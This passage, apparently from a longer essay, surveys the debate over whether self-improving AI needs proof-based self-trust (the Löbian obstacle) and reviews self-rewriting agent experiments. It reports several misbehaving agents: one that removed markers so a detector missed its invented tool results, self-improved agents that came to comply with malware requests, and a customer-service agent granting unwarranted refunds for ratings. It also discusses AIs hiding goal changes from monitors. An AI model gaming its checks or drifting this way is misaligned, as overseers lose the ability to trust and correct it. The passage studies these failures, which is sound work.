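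Another commenter asked why the risks would fall. They could fall if humanity or lesser AIs solved many problems for the AI between rewrites, but the commenter found both that much help and that much time implausible. The reply, again apparently from Jonah, was that China's economy stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly dependably, and that an AI's goals might similarly become more stable. This comparison is weak because an economy can recover from a bad year, whereas an AI that has lost its goals has no reason to restore them. A better reason to expect the risks to fall is that each version is better at checking its successor than the previous version was. But each successor is also more complicated, and it isn't obvious whether the AI's checking ability or its successors' complexity will grow faster.

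### Risks that do not accumulate

Whether the risks from separate rewrites are independent matters as much as their size. Suppose an AI checks all its rewrites with a single method, which has a 1% chance of being flawed but never lets a harmful rewrite through if it is sound. The risk that any harmful rewrite gets through is then at most 1%, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a billion times.

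Yudkowsky wanted a method whose risk of error does not accumulate over many rewrites. Mathematical proof has this property because a valid proof from true axioms never leads to a false conclusion. The billionth theorem is as reliable as the first, so any doubt about the axioms counts only once. He thought proof especially suited the early stages of self-improvement, because they would happen on a computer chip, which is a highly predictable environment.

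Proof could also let an AI make many small improvements without re-examining itself from scratch each time. A participant in the thread, apparently Yudkowsky, explained that if the AI approves each change by proving a certain theorem, a small change requires it to redo only a small part of the proof.

Muehlhauser doubted that proof could cover a whole AI. He told Fallenstein that formal verification scales badly because the computation becomes intractable and because people need many hours to write a correct specification, the formal statement of what a program should do. Engineers therefore use it for small, critical parts of a system, such as flight-control software. Fallenstein still expected a future AI to prove theorems about all of its parts, because it would be smarter than people and would not tire of the work. Its designers could also give it mathematical intuitions about code that,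 unlike human ones, were easy to turn into formal proofs.

Some of those theorems would be modest. For an image-recognition program, the AI might prove only that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works under assumptions that experience supports. Fallenstein was willing to leave the rest to experience because an AI can recover from misreading an image. But Fallenstein did not think experience would be enough for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

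This division makes the demand for proof more realistic, because only a small part of the AI would need the strictest proofs. But it assumes that this part is separate from the rest. If a system learns its skills and goals together and stores both in the same set of numbers, there may be no separate piece of code to verify.

### Why testing may not be enough

Engineers usually establish that something is reliable by trying it many times. If they see no failures in N independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. They would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.05%, which might be feasible, but about 300 billion to show that it is below 1 in 100 billion.

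Yudkowsky's example of an unsuitable method was an evolutionary algorithm that scores programs by their average performance on a set of test problems. A rewrite that improves performance on 9,999 problems but corrupts the AI's goals on the last one would still have an excellent average. He was most concerned about changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals, because one failure there could be catastrophic.

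The trials also have to resemble the situation that matters, and running more of them would not ensure that. As Fallenstein explained to MIRI, the question about an early rewrite is whether it will still lead to the intended results once the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. People cannot simulate that without comparable resources, so even if they test the rewrite 6,000 times in a laboratory, they learn only how the AI behaves there.

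An AI that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

A commenter in the thread compared an AI that edits its own source code to a person who takes a drug they have just invented. People mostly learn which drugs are safe from what happened to earlier users, but a new drug has none. The drug might also remove the desire to undo its effects, for example by curing depression but leaving the person unable to want anything. The commenter thought proofs might help an AI work out the effects of a change before making it, but saw many practical obstacles besides the Löbian one.

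### Why proofs about successors have to be abstract

An AI could avoid the Löbian obstacle if it could calculate and check every action its successor would take. Fallenstein and Soares explained in 2015 that it can't do this when the successor is smarter, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly, as the Vingean principle requires.

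Fallenstein gave Steinhardt an example of what this reasoning would have to cover. A distant descendant of today's AI might have whole solar systems' worth of computing power, and we would want to know that it would not run simulations that happened to contain suffering beings. The first AI cannot inspect that descendant's code, so it would have to argue that each program in the chain will reason correctly about the program it creates. A proof-based agent needs the soundness schema for this argument, but Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own soundness schema.

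Abstract reasoning doesn't always lead to this problem. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who decided to run the program without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. Knowing how it searched through possible continuations gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. They didn't need a formal proof that it would play well, and if it had played badly, they would have lost only a chess match.

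An AI could judge its successors in the same way. Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, imagines an AI that shares people's values, estimates quantities as well as they do, and is considering building a successor with the same values. The AI can estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it, like any other quantity, and has no reason to get it systematically wrong. It can therefore give the successor the right weight in its plans without an axiom that its own reasoning is sound.

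Löb's theorem would not stop an AI that accurately estimates how likely its successor is to keep the AI's goals, but the correct estimate might be only 95%. The obstacle appears only when an AI needs to be nearly certain about a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and tries to reach that certainty by proof.

### Steinhardt's alternatives to Löbian reasoning

Steinhardt doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, or would be able to. He would first have tried using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money is a martingale if he makes only fair bets. Dai asked what the random quantity would be for an AI, and Fallenstein worked out a version of the approach.

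We can score the AI's condition at time t with a number X(t) between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means catastrophe and is permanent. The AI rewrites itself only if its expected score afterwards is at least as high as its present score.

1. The expected score at any later time is then at least X(t).
2. No score is higher than 1, so the expected score cannot be higher than the probability that the score is above 0.
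3. The probability that the AI avoids catastrophe is therefore at least X(t), no matter how long it runs.

An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even though single rewrites can be fairly risky. It could even take the whole 1% risk on one rewrite, as long as success would raise its score to 1. (Steinhardt pointed out that the correct name for this version, in which the expected score may also rise, is a submartingale.)

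Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal. People want an AI with a good chance of never failing, and the condition on the score describes such an AI without explaining how to build one. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can be important because it can suggest new approaches. For instance, an AI might accept a risk only when it expects to gain information that will reduce later risks.

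Fallenstein later conceded to MIRI that martingales sometimes allow somewhat larger risks, but said that the AI would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. For example, if an AI allows a total risk of 1% across a billion rewrites, no more than a million of them can each have a risk above 1 in 100 million, no matter how it divides the total.

The score also needs a statistical guarantee behind it. A participant in the thread, apparently Yudkowsky, could not see what would supply one, since a guarantee based on testing fails whenever the context changes. Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests assume that every case is alike. He had used a related technique in his research on verifying systems with random behaviour. But that kind of verification starts from a mathematical model of the system, and nobody has a comparable model of how a rewrite affects an AI's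 goals.

His second proposal was that the AI should choose rewrites that are easy to verify. He imagined a program planning to replace the function that chooses its actions. The program tries to show that from some point onwards, the new function will always produce higher utility than the old one. If it checks the replacement by searching a finite list of moves between groups of states, the list doesn't have to be exact. The program can count a move from one group to another as possible whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. Because the list then includes every move that could happen, and perhaps some that never do, a disaster is ruled out if no sequence of moves on the list leads to one.

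He also suggested a more general rule that every proposed rewrite must come with a proof that it is safe. The AI would have to reject safe rewrites that it couldn't prove safe, but he did not think this would restrict it much.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this rule. The worry was that an AI following the rule cannot approve a successor that also follows it, not that some obscure safe rewrites have no proof. Fallenstein also noticed that Steinhardt was relying on an inference he would deny to the AI. Steinhardt took the first AI to be safe because it would accept only rewrites with proofs of safety, which assumes that whatever the AI proves safe is safe.

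Part of their disagreement came from conflating two theorems. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Programmers get around it by analysing only some programs. A commenter who worked on the theory of programming languages said that researchers design languages and methods of analysis in which the undecidable questions cannot arise, but that these questions return in programs that reason about other programs. Löb's theorem is a different limit. An AI can get around it by choosing a convenient successor only if it can check that successor without relying on the soundness of the successor's proofs.

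Steinhardt thought restricting the AI to successors it could analyse directly was less of a handicap than it sounds, because techniques for direct analysis have been very successful with fairly complex systems. Fallenstein thought the restriction would limit the design of later versions too much.

Steinhardt had complained about the lack of concrete examples. Fallenstein could describe toy AIs that ran into the obstacle but not a real one, explaining that nobody could yet describe any real AI with general intelligence. Another commenter, in the *Tiling Agents* thread, had made a similar request and was given the example of an agent that is offered $10 to kill itself, which is Dai's shutdown problem with a payment added. The commenter answered that this would trouble only an agent that acts on proofs, and was told that probabilities weaken the impossibility results but that nobody had yet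 shown how a probabilistic agent could trust itself. Later work has partly filled that gap, under strong assumptions.

Fallenstein acknowledged that some other form of reasoning might be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem, but asked how anyone would find it. Unless almost every kind of reasoning is easy to make safe, AI researchers are unlikely to find a safe one by accident. That is a good reason to look for one deliberately, but it does not show that safe reasoning has to resemble logic.

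### Tens of rewrites or billions

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein assumed a very long series of rewrites. Christiano thinks that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading, and that the right number might be in the tens in the most extreme case. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system about 13.8 times as efficient, and twenty make it about 190 times as efficient. Once AIs do most of the design work, a few such steps would make them so much better at it that people's earlier contributions would be obsolete.

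Developers could also save up small changes and release them together. Christiano calculates that waiting until the changes add up to a 30% gain would slow progress by less than 25%, because in the worst case the system works at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it could have had.

Christiano argues that combining a million small changes into one release carries less risk than the sum of a million small risks, because failures in related changes are highly correlated. An ordinary software update contains many small parts, and although updates often fail, they fail far less often than they would if every part carried a substantial risk of its own. Combining changes also gives people one product to examine thoroughly instead of a million.

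With 20 releases, the designers need to keep the risk from each to about 0.05%. Suppose that a new version has a 5% chance of having the wrong goals, and that checks catch 99% of such cases before release. The remaining risk is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. Catching 99% of such errors would be difficult, but engineers could work towards that target without a theory of self-trust.

Christiano gives some reasons to think that rewrites could be reliable enough. The most worrying error is one that subtly changes a program's goals, leaves it otherwise working almost exactly as intended, and leads it to hide the change. Avoiding it should be much easier than avoiding all errors. Earlier versions can watch their successors at work. If a system has to calculate whether deception is worthwhile, overseers may be able to monitor the calculation. And an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervisory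 systems fail at once.

The last of these reasons is the least secure. If developers train all the supervisors in similar ways, or build each from the one before, the supervisors may share blind spots and miss the same errors. Correlation between supervisors therefore makes a second opinion less valuable, although correlation between rewrites helps by keeping risks from accumulating.

Christiano's low number also covers only the period in which human preparation matters. An AI that has improved itself 20 times may do so millions more times, and the original goals have to survive those rewrites too. His view requires later versions to check their successors well enough that the risk keeps falling, as in the halving sequence. He expects an AI with human-level reasoning to assess a system's reliability as well as people do. This makes it plausible that the risk would fall, but doesn't establish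 how fast.

### What a proof leaves open

Even an AI that had solved the Löbian obstacle could prove only what follows from its axioms, and some of those axioms would be about the physical world. Suppose one axiom states that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it, but on the real chip, heavy use of neighbouring cells can also change the value. Every proof about the AI's behaviour could then be valid, and the AI could still behave differently. Designers can reduce the danger from random faults with error correction, but the proofs for all the rewrites depend on the same axioms, so a false axiom about the hardware can undermine every rewrite.

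The AI's standards of reasoning could be wrong too. If designers leave out a kind of argument that people accept, the first AI may treat such arguments as mistakes and build successors that also reject them. Christiano doubts that the omission would be permanent. He expects any AI that predicts well to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce accurate predictions, and he thinks people came to their own rules of logic in much the same way. This seems reasonable for reasoning about facts, but making accurate predictions would not correct a wrong goal.

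The specification might also fail to describe what people want. The chance of a good outcome is at most the chance that the original goals are right multiplied by the chance that they survive. If the designers have an 80% chance of specifying the goals correctly, and the goals have a 99% chance of surviving, that limit is about 79%. Perfect goal stability would raise it to only 80%, while a specification that was 95% likely to be correct would raise it to about 94%. Once goals are fairly stable, making them more stable helps little unless the designers are already very likely to have chosen the right ones.

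Self-trust can do harm if the goals are wrong, because an AI with perfect self-trust would pass a bad goal on to every successor. An AI that loses its goals easily might at least be open to correction. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* treats it as a separate challenge to ensure that an AI will "assist and cooperate with its programmers" as they improve its design, because early AI systems will inevitably contain mistakes. A solution to the Löbian obstacle would not produce this cooperation. It would only preserve the first AI's willingness or unwillingness to accept correction.

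### Unsafe, or not guaranteed safe

To show that self-improving AI will be unsafe without a solution to the Löbian obstacle, we would need to know how risky its rewrites actually are. The formula gives only the highest risk that a chosen standard allows. If an AI makes a billion rewrites, each with an independent risk of even 1 in 100 million, its chance of keeping its goals is about 1 in 22,000. Few engineering processes have a lower failure rate than 1 in 100 million, so a bad outcome is very likely if the risk never falls and failures are never correlated. Participants in the debate gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. The number of rewrites also matters, since with only 20 rewrites, a 1% risk each time leaves the goals an 82% chance of surviving.

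The argument better supports the claim about guarantees. When an AI is about to begin a very long series of rewrites, testing cannot show that the risk is low enough, even if it is. Fallenstein told MIRI in 2013 that formally verified proof was the only known way to be confident enough in abstract conclusions about situations that nobody can simulate. An AI that uses such proofs to approve equally strong successors has to deal with the Löbian obstacle. A designer could still avoid the obstacle with a fixed verifier, or perhaps with successors simple enough to analyse directly, so the argument supports the need for some reliable basis for trust more strongly than the need for this particular one.

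Reducing the number of rewrites weakens the argument considerably, but it doesn't make testing sufficient. An AI that reached superintelligence in 20 steps would have to change much more at each step than one that took a billion. Each new version would be less like anything its developers had tested, and they would have more trouble showing that its risk was below 0.05%.

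## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves without proofs

Löb's theorem does not apply to an AI that tries a rewrite, tests the result and keeps the rewrite if the score goes up. Only experiments can settle whether such an AI can become much more capable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version of Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine until language models became good enough to act as programmers. Researchers have now built several, all without the proofs.

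### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. A tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another. In their experiments, for example, two agents added a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, but designed it differently. One then solved 23.3% of its test tasks and the other 40.5%.

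The system begins with a single coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The program gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A rewrite changes this program but not the language model.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent short of a perfect score has some chance.
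2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising agents go on to a larger set.

The tasks come from one of two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems reported in open-source Python projects and checks the agent's fixes with hidden tests. Polyglot uses smaller exercises in several programming languages. The benchmark score replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's design requires. Zhang and her co-authors chose programming because rewriting a coding agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at rewriting itself.

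After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents could view and replace selected lines of a file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose among them. The best agent's SWE-bench score was comparable to that of the best human-designed open-source agent, but below those of the best proprietary agents.

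The researchers ran three reduced versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task sample, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

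In the third version, the first agent writes every change, so the system doesn't get better at improving itself. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on the Polyglot sample. So more than half of the gain came from an unchanging agent trying many ideas and testing them. Improving the agent that writes the changes added the rest, and the version without this levelled off early.

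The archive mattered more. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code. In Fallenstein's story, operators restore a saved copy whenever an AI breaks. The archive does the same job automatically, and it works even when about half of all rewrites break something essential. It also lets the system go back to a mediocre agent that turns out to be a good starting point. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

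Some of the agents' gains carried over to a different benchmark or language model. The best SWE-bench agent had never been scored on Polyglot during its development, yet it solved 28.9% of the tasks there, twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. Other transfers were much weaker. Two stronger models each scored little more than one point higher in the agent evolved on Polyglot than in the first agent.

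In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the subset used in these experiments, as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret as a level of skill. The comparison between the first and last agents is less affected, because both used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests.

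The language model, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and the rules for admitting agents to the archive all stayed the same throughout. The benchmark was a fixed verifier, as in the formal constructions, except that it checked test results instead of proofs, and no agent had to decide whether to trust its successor.

### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

Zhang and her co-authors also ran the machine to try to evolve an agent that didn't invent the results of commands. When their language model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

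The program inserted special markers whenever the model used a real tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations and a second point for using real tools throughout, so a perfect score was 2.0.

One lineage reached 1.67 without cheating, for example by deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two rewrites, the last of which removed the markers from the log despite an instruction to leave them alone. Without the markers, the detector could not find the invented results, though the model kept producing them. The agents could not see the detector's code while they rewrote themselves, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could.

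This is a small example of what Yudkowsky feared from selection by test scores. The system did what its acceptance rule rewarded, and people noticed the fault only by reading the code, which they could do because the agent was simple. The episode shows that a test can stop measuring what its designers care about after just two rewrites, well before risk could accumulate over thousands. It is not evidence about whether an agent's goals change, since the score was the system's only goal throughout.

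### Machines that judge descendants, and machines that change the judge

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose parents that score well themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by how well it and all its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of such a group, called a clade.

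Suppose agent A passes 40 of 100 tests, and its descendants together pass 90 of 300. Agent B passes 35 of 100, but its descendants together pass 150 of 300. The pooled rates are 130/400, or 32.5%, for A and 185/400, or about 46%, for B, so the machine would tend to build on B, although A is the better programmer.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that this method needs fewer trials than the Darwin machine's. It also cites a theorem that, if the criterion of success stays fixed, an oracle giving the true value of every clade would be enough to implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Such an oracle would show how an agent's successors would turn out, so trusting them would be no problem, as with the reflective oracles that Demski set aside. The real system can only estimate a clade's value from the descendants it has tried.

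Both machines keep the same tests throughout. Iacob and his co-authors wanted the tests to improve too, partly because some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no benchmark. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

Their archive contains evaluators as well as agents that do the work. The system divides its run into epochs, and in each epoch one frozen evaluator grades all the agents. Other evaluators compete to replace it on a separate set of examples that people have already labelled, such as papers that reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because the old and new grades would not be comparable.

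If Q(e) is evaluator e's true score on the labelled examples, and every estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then a replacement satisfies

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If estimates are accurate to within two points, for example, a new evaluator can be at most four points worse than the one it replaces. This bound applies to a single replacement, so small losses could add up over many epochs if each comparison introduces new errors. When the system compares evaluators exactly on the full set of examples, every replacement is an improvement on that set.

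On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, Iacob and his co-authors compared their Red Queen machine with a version of the Huxley machine whose evaluator stays fixed. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort to rewrite the agents and at low effort for the agents' attempts at the tasks. The Red Queen machine's best agent passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator machine's best agent and 68.8% for Astra at low effort in a standard, unevolved program. The two machines were about level after using the same amount of computation, but the fixed-evaluator machine found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen machine kept improving.

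The gain on Polyglot was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, but the Red Queen machine needed less computation to get there. In paper writing, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, up from 21.8% for the baseline. That result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well the panel's judgments match the quality of the science. The researchers did correct one bias. They collected machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, rewarded its successors for rejecting them, and ended up with a reviewer equally strict with human and machine authors.

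Other recent systems extend what a program may rewrite. Hyperagents (2026) can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, which the Darwin machine could not fully do, and they also work outside programming. The survey describes Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which builds and changes its own tools during a task. The Red Queen machine lets agents edit nearly everything in the shared program, but they cannot edit the scoring system, the code that runs the search or the human labels.

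### Safety before and after self-improvement

None of these results shows whether a system keeps its goals. Zhang and her co-authors monitored their agents and found no harmful behaviour, but their acceptance rule measured only programming ability. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked in four kinds of system for "misevolution", their term for an agent's self-improvement taking a harmful turn that nobody intended.

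The first kind of program retrains its own language model. In the Absolute Zero method, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Shao and his co-authors tested such models on standard sets of harmful requests before and after this training, and every model behaved less safely afterwards. They also trained two small models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

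The second kind leaves the model unchanged and accumulates memories. A coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model worked through three rounds of SWE-bench problems and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for malicious software.

| | Refused | Complied successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-improvement | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| After, with a warning not to treat memories as rules | 66.9% | 13.1% |

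A customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 of 100 simulated rounds but had collapsed by the 60th. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Developers who found it safe at round 50 would have learned little about its behaviour at round 60.

The third kind of system reorganises its own workflow, the sequence of steps by which it produces an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming, one system's workflow was to make three independent attempts and combine them into a final answer. With this seemingly harmless workflow, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its rate of successful compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. This happened because the final step favoured detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless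 imitation.

The fourth kind makes or collects tools. Agents built on eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. They also almost never refused to adopt outside software containing hidden malicious code. They refused more often when told to check for it, with one model's refusals rising from about 7% to 69%. The agents were careless, but the tests don't compare an agent with its earlier self, so the results are weak evidence that self-improvement made anything worse.

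An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has lost a behaviour its developers wanted, but it has not necessarily acquired a new goal. In the memory and workflow experiments, the language model itself didn't change. When Shao and his co-authors gave seven leading models invented memories of past experiences, the models often put high ratings ahead of the user's interests, but none did so without the memories. Developers could undo that kind of damage by deleting a file. Retraining is closer to what Fallenstein had in mind, because the change is spread through the model and the attempted repair only partly worked.

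A solution to the Löbian obstacle probably would not have prevented any of this either. The systems were trying to get better at programming or to earn good ratings, and they kept those aims. An agent with perfectly stable goals that cared only about solving programming problems would have had no reason to object to the same changes. The problem was that the rule for accepting a change did not include safety. Developers should add safety tests to the rule, but the customer-service agent shows how a system can pass such tests and fail soon afterwards. The results therefore support one premise of the safety claim, that good behaviour now does not guarantee good behaviour after further self-improvement, but they give no particular support to proof-based self-trust as the remedy.

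### Does sustained improvement need introspection?

Many self-improvement loops stop making progress. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) collects examples. When a language model criticises and revises its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and can make it worse. Models trained on text from earlier models lose variety from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse.

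The group, led by Jiang Zhang, suspects a common cause and borrows an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s he asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, since machines usually make things simpler than they are. He concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build equally or more complex ones, while below that level each generation is simpler than the last. His self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a new machine. It then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine, so the description doesn't have to describe itself.

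Jiang Zhang and his co-authors propose that the equivalent ability for software is introspection, meaning that a program can simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that such programs exist. It states that for any computable rule f that turns every program into another program, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

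1. Let f_T turn a program x into one that simulates x for at most T steps. By Kleene's theorem, some program behaves exactly like a simulation of itself.
2. Add a function V that evaluates the simulated run and a function M that modifies the code in response. The combined rule is f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T, which means "simulate, then evaluate, then modify".
3. Apply Kleene's theorem again. Some program ω simulates itself, evaluates what it sees and produces a modified version of its own code.

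The modified version can do the same, and so on. The group's "introspection threshold conjecture" is that, in their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if the first program in the series has this structure. They think today's language models do not meet this condition, partly because a model cannot read and simulate all of its own parameters.

If they are right, this would be a new capability claim, since AI would again have to overcome a theoretical problem to keep improving itself. But that problem would differ from the Löbian obstacle, because a program can run its own code without proving that the code's conclusions are true. Jiang Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, placing their programs below the level of formal self-proof that Löb's theorem rules out. They also show how to choose V and M so that the program matches Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. That version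 would presumably have the problem that Fallenstein and Soares found in the original, but a program that evaluates itself by testing would not.

There are also reasons to doubt that the threshold limits AI in practice. Kleene's theorem shows that introspective programs are possible, but not that they are necessary. The group's theorem about necessity applies only to self-contained programs that can modify every part of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not self-contained because, as the group points out, it relies on a company's language model and on benchmarks that people wrote. It still improves, and a laboratory could keep supplying better models and benchmarks indefinitely.

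In the Red Queen experiment, the machine with a fixed evaluator stalled on DeepSWE, while a machine with better evaluation kept improving without deeper access to its own workings. In that case at least, the bottleneck was feedback. Model collapse has a separate cause, and the group accepts that it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Their conjecture also leaves open whether an introspective system would improve, since that depends on how it evaluates and modifies itself.

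### The utility–learning tension

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) locate the danger in how a system learns from limited data. They consider an agent that accepts any change that raises its utility on its current evidence. Such a change can also make the agent more flexible than its data can support, so that it can fit anything, including noise. They call this conflict the utility–learning tension.

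An agent might have to sort points on a line into two groups using the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best possible fit to the points the agent has seen. With 20 points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labels, even random ones. So if the agent keeps raising the degree because the fit improves, it will eventually classify all the points it has seen correctly, but this gives no reason to expect success on new points.

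The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line it is d + 1. Let G be the family of all rules that the agent could ever reach by modifying itself. Wang and his co-authors prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

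The guarantee assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source. Whatever that source is, a large enough sample, of a size fixed in advance, will very probably lead the agent close to the best rule in the family.

They also propose a "Two-Gate" rule for accepting changes. A new version must stay within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K, and it must beat the old version on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is a margin the designers choose.

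1. The new version's true error is at most its measured error plus ε.
2. Its measured error is at least 2ε + τ below the old version's measured error.
3. The old version's measured error is at most its true error plus ε.
4. So the new version's true error is at least τ below the old version's.

The value of ε covers the whole family at once, so the chance that the guarantee fails is the same after a thousand changes as after one. Yudkowsky looked to mathematical proof for a method whose risk does not accumulate, and this statistical test has the same property. However, the guarantee assumes that the source of data does not change, and an AI that becomes far more powerful will face situations unlike those in its validation set. The rule also limits how much the agent can improve. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10% and τ is one percentage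 point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

The result is closest to the claim about guarantees, applied to learning instead of goals, and it does not revive the capability claim. The agents in the model accept changes on the basis of formal proof, but they prove only that utility rises on the evidence they already have. That is a finite calculation, so they never have to rely on a successor's proofs, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. An agent with unlimited flexibility loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but the theorem does not imply that it will stop improving. It may still learn well from the data it actually encounters.

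An agent that can rewrite its own acceptance rule may have an incentive to loosen it. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit on flexibility. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the rule itself. The third option resembles an agent approving its successor, though checking a numerical limit may be much easier than showing that all of a successor's conclusions are true.

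*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the tension to safety. Human feedback and safety training are also finite samples from which a system has to generalise. If a system makes itself too flexible, it may satisfy every correction it receives without learning the general principle behind them. It could then become harder to correct even as its task scores rise. The misevolution experiments are consistent with this worry but do not test it, because nobody measured how flexible those systems had become.

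### How far the experiments reach

All of the self-rewriting machines improved without a solution to the Löbian obstacle, so self-improvement does not in itself require one. The capability claim is narrower because it concerns improvement to superhuman ability, which these experiments do not come close to testing.

One reason is that most of these machines rewrote the program around a language model and left the model itself unchanged. Zhang and her co-authors hoped that later versions would rewrite their own training code, but considered this too expensive to try. A better program can make fuller use of a model's ability, but only up to a point. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen machine's agent was 13.3 points ahead of the standard program when both used Astra at low effort. At high effort the lead shrank to 2.7 points (85.7% against 83.0%), and the fixed-evaluator machine's agent fell slightly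 behind the standard program. Much of what the machines found seems to have been ways to get results at low effort that the model could already reach by thinking longer, although scores this high also leave less room for improvement.

The other reason is that the tests came from people. Programmers wrote the coding problems, and human reviewers and graders supplied the labels that the Red Queen machine used to choose its evaluators. Iacob and his co-authors acknowledge that such labels may limit how good an evaluator can become, and they added adversarial examples partly to get past that limit. The limit may not matter in some fields, since a computer can run a program or check a formal proof no matter how clever its author is. Where quality depends on judgement, a machine that had surpassed its human graders would need another way to test whether its next rewrite was an improvement.

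## AI systems used to build their successors at the laboratories

Most of the self-rewriting programs kept the same language model throughout, because training a new one cost too much. AI companies train new models regularly, and their existing models now do much of the work. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and for OpenAI, the relevant rewrite is the step from one model to the next. Neither company waits for a proof that the next model will share its predecessor's goals. Their experience is therefore the closest thing to a real test of the capability claim, although the companies themselves supply almost all of the figures.

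### How much of the work AI does

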